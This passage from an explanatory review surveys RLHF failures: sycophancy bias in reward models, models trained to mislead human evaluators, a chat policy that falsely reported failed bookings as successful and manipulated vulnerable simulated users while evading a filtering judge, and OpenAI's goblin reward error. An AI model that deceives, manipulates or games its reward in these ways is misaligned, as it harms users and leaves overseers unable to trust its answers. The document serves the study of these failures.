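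Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others. These responses may differ from those a policy would write without such instructions.

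Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. Thumbs ratings meet this condition because each one comes from the user who asked the question.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because comparisons cannot separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. That holds in the worked example as long as the labellers stay the same, but not once they check facts, so the conclusion is too strong for questions with a known answer. It is more persuasive for advice and matters of taste, where labellers have little to check. Labellers may also have other biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that sustained strain may change which answers labellers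 reward, whether or not those answers agree with the user.

A developer who cannot get better labels could adjust the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that stops training from making such agreement more common. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.41 points returns the policy to the starting model's 20% rate of agreement but does not lower it further. The method also requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The proposal remains theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

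### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

Labellers can also choose a wrong answer because it persuades them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge answers from a model before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

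| Task and training reward | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than right, so a reward model retrained on their judgements would have learned from mostly false labels.

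These figures probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading policy received only the start of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

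Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full text and using a newer policy that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the text again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They question how far training on paid annotators' judgements actually leads models to mislead, but note that training on user feedback has already done so in deployed products.

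One remedy is to help the evaluators. Wen and colleagues list several methods, such as having language models write critiques, write test cases or debate each other. They add that researchers had mostly not tested these methods on convincing errors, which are the ones that matter for retraining.

### Ratings that reward harm to a few users

A policy can get a good average rating while treating a few users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected ratings of the latest policy's conversations and trained the model on them. Within a few rounds, the policy was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging some users to give in to harmful urges.

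In the therapy-style conversations, the policy learned to do this even when only 2% of the users rewarded it. It encouraged those users and gave the rest normal advice. These users were easier to identify than they would be in real life, because the prompts included background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Still, an A/B test that reported only average satisfaction would not have revealed the problem.

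Williams and colleagues also tried using a language-model judge to remove the harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not catch.

### A reward that favoured goblins

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described another reward error in deployed models. *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, explains why several models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors.

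The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for them to be included in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions occurred. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI had instructed this personality to use playful language, but suspected that training had also contributed to the mentions.

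OpenAI researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward that stood out was the one meant to encourage the Nerdy style, which scored outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the data sets in the audit. Such a gap tends to make the words more common, according to Wang and colleagues' covariance formula.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Some of this increase was probably direct transfer, since the same network produces both kinds of answer. Reusing the model's outputs as training data may have added to the increase, because fine-tuning on earlier rollouts teaches a model to imitate any habits that a faulty reward produced in them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning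 data for GPT-5.5, and further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of training data. It did not retrain that reward on corrected examples. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

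Outsiders could check that instruction, but they have only OpenAI's word for the audit. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that users noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained it. The audit's evidence is more specific than the evidence in the GPT-4o case because it identifies one reward and compares that reward's scores directly. A training run without the reward would have tested the explanation, but OpenAI doesn't report one. It also gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.
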